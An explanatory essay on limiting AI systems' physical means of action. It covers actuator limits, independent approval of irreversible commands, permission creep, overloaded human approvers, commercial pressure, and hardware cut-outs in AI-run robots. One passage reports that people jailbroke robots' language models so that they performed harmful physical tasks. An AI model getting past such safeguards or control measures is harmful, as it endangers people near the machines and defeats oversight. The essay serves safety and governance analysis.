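If an AI would need particular means of action to cause a catastrophe, people can lower the risk by withholding them, however intelligent the model is. This safeguard is separate from making models less capable or giving them better goals, and it can fail separately. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on AI, notes that the same perception model can be harmless by itself and hazardous once connected to actuators. A limit on the actuators applies even if nobody has noticed the fault in the model.

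To prevent mass harm, it helps most to guard the few actions that could cause it, for instance by requiring a second, independent approval before an irreversible command. A daily spending limit would do little, because a single cheap action might be enough. To guard against gradual loss of control, the council needs engineers who can still run the water system and a contract that it can end. To delay an AI's self-sufficiency, people could keep some essential stages of chip making or power generation in human hands and avoid putting the whole chain under one system.

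Such limits have to be maintained, because an operator who began by letting a model read maintenance records may later let it order parts, then schedule the repairs, without anyone reconsidering its combined permissions. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that the restrictions in place on the first day are incomplete evidence of which restrictions will hold later. They add that a human approver needs enough information, skill and time, and a real ability to refuse. An approver who gets 500 requests in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each.

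The minute spent on approval also slows the work, so a competitor that skips it will be faster and cheaper. Robot makers have strong reasons to sell robots that can do more with less supervision. Global Times reports that Agibot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to two billion yuan (about $300 million), nearly twice its revenue for all of 2025. Feng and colleagues write that the industry concentrates on precision and cost and often adds security as an afterthought. Standards for connecting equipment add to the pressure, because another device is easiest to connect when its driver already exists.

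The evidence on safety gives little reason to relax the limits. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which people "jailbroke" the language models inside commercially available robots, wording requests to get past the safeguards. The robots could then carry out harmful physical tasks. They also cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. Those reports don't by themselves show that the AI caused the injuries, because a workplace that brings in robots may also speed up the work around them.

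Filters that check a model's words can miss physical danger. "Put the glass down there" is a harmless sentence, but following it could break the glass if the table is tilted, or injure someone if the glass holds acid. Feng and colleagues explain that a text filter doesn't check whether an action is safe for a particular machine in a particular place. They want systems to test each planned action against physical constraints, and hardware to block unsafe commands regardless of what the model intended. Like a boiler's cut-out, such hardware can't be persuaded to allow an unsafe command.

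A cut-out works on a boiler because engineers know in advance what overheating looks like. But nobody can list every dangerous state of a machine that moves among people and takes instructions in ordinary language, so Perlo and colleagues call for mandatory testing and certification, along with clearer rules about who pays when a robot hurts someone. They consider existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars insufficient, partly because they fit poorly with highly autonomous machines that keep learning. A robot that has learned from a year of work or received a new model may no longer behave as it did when it was tested.
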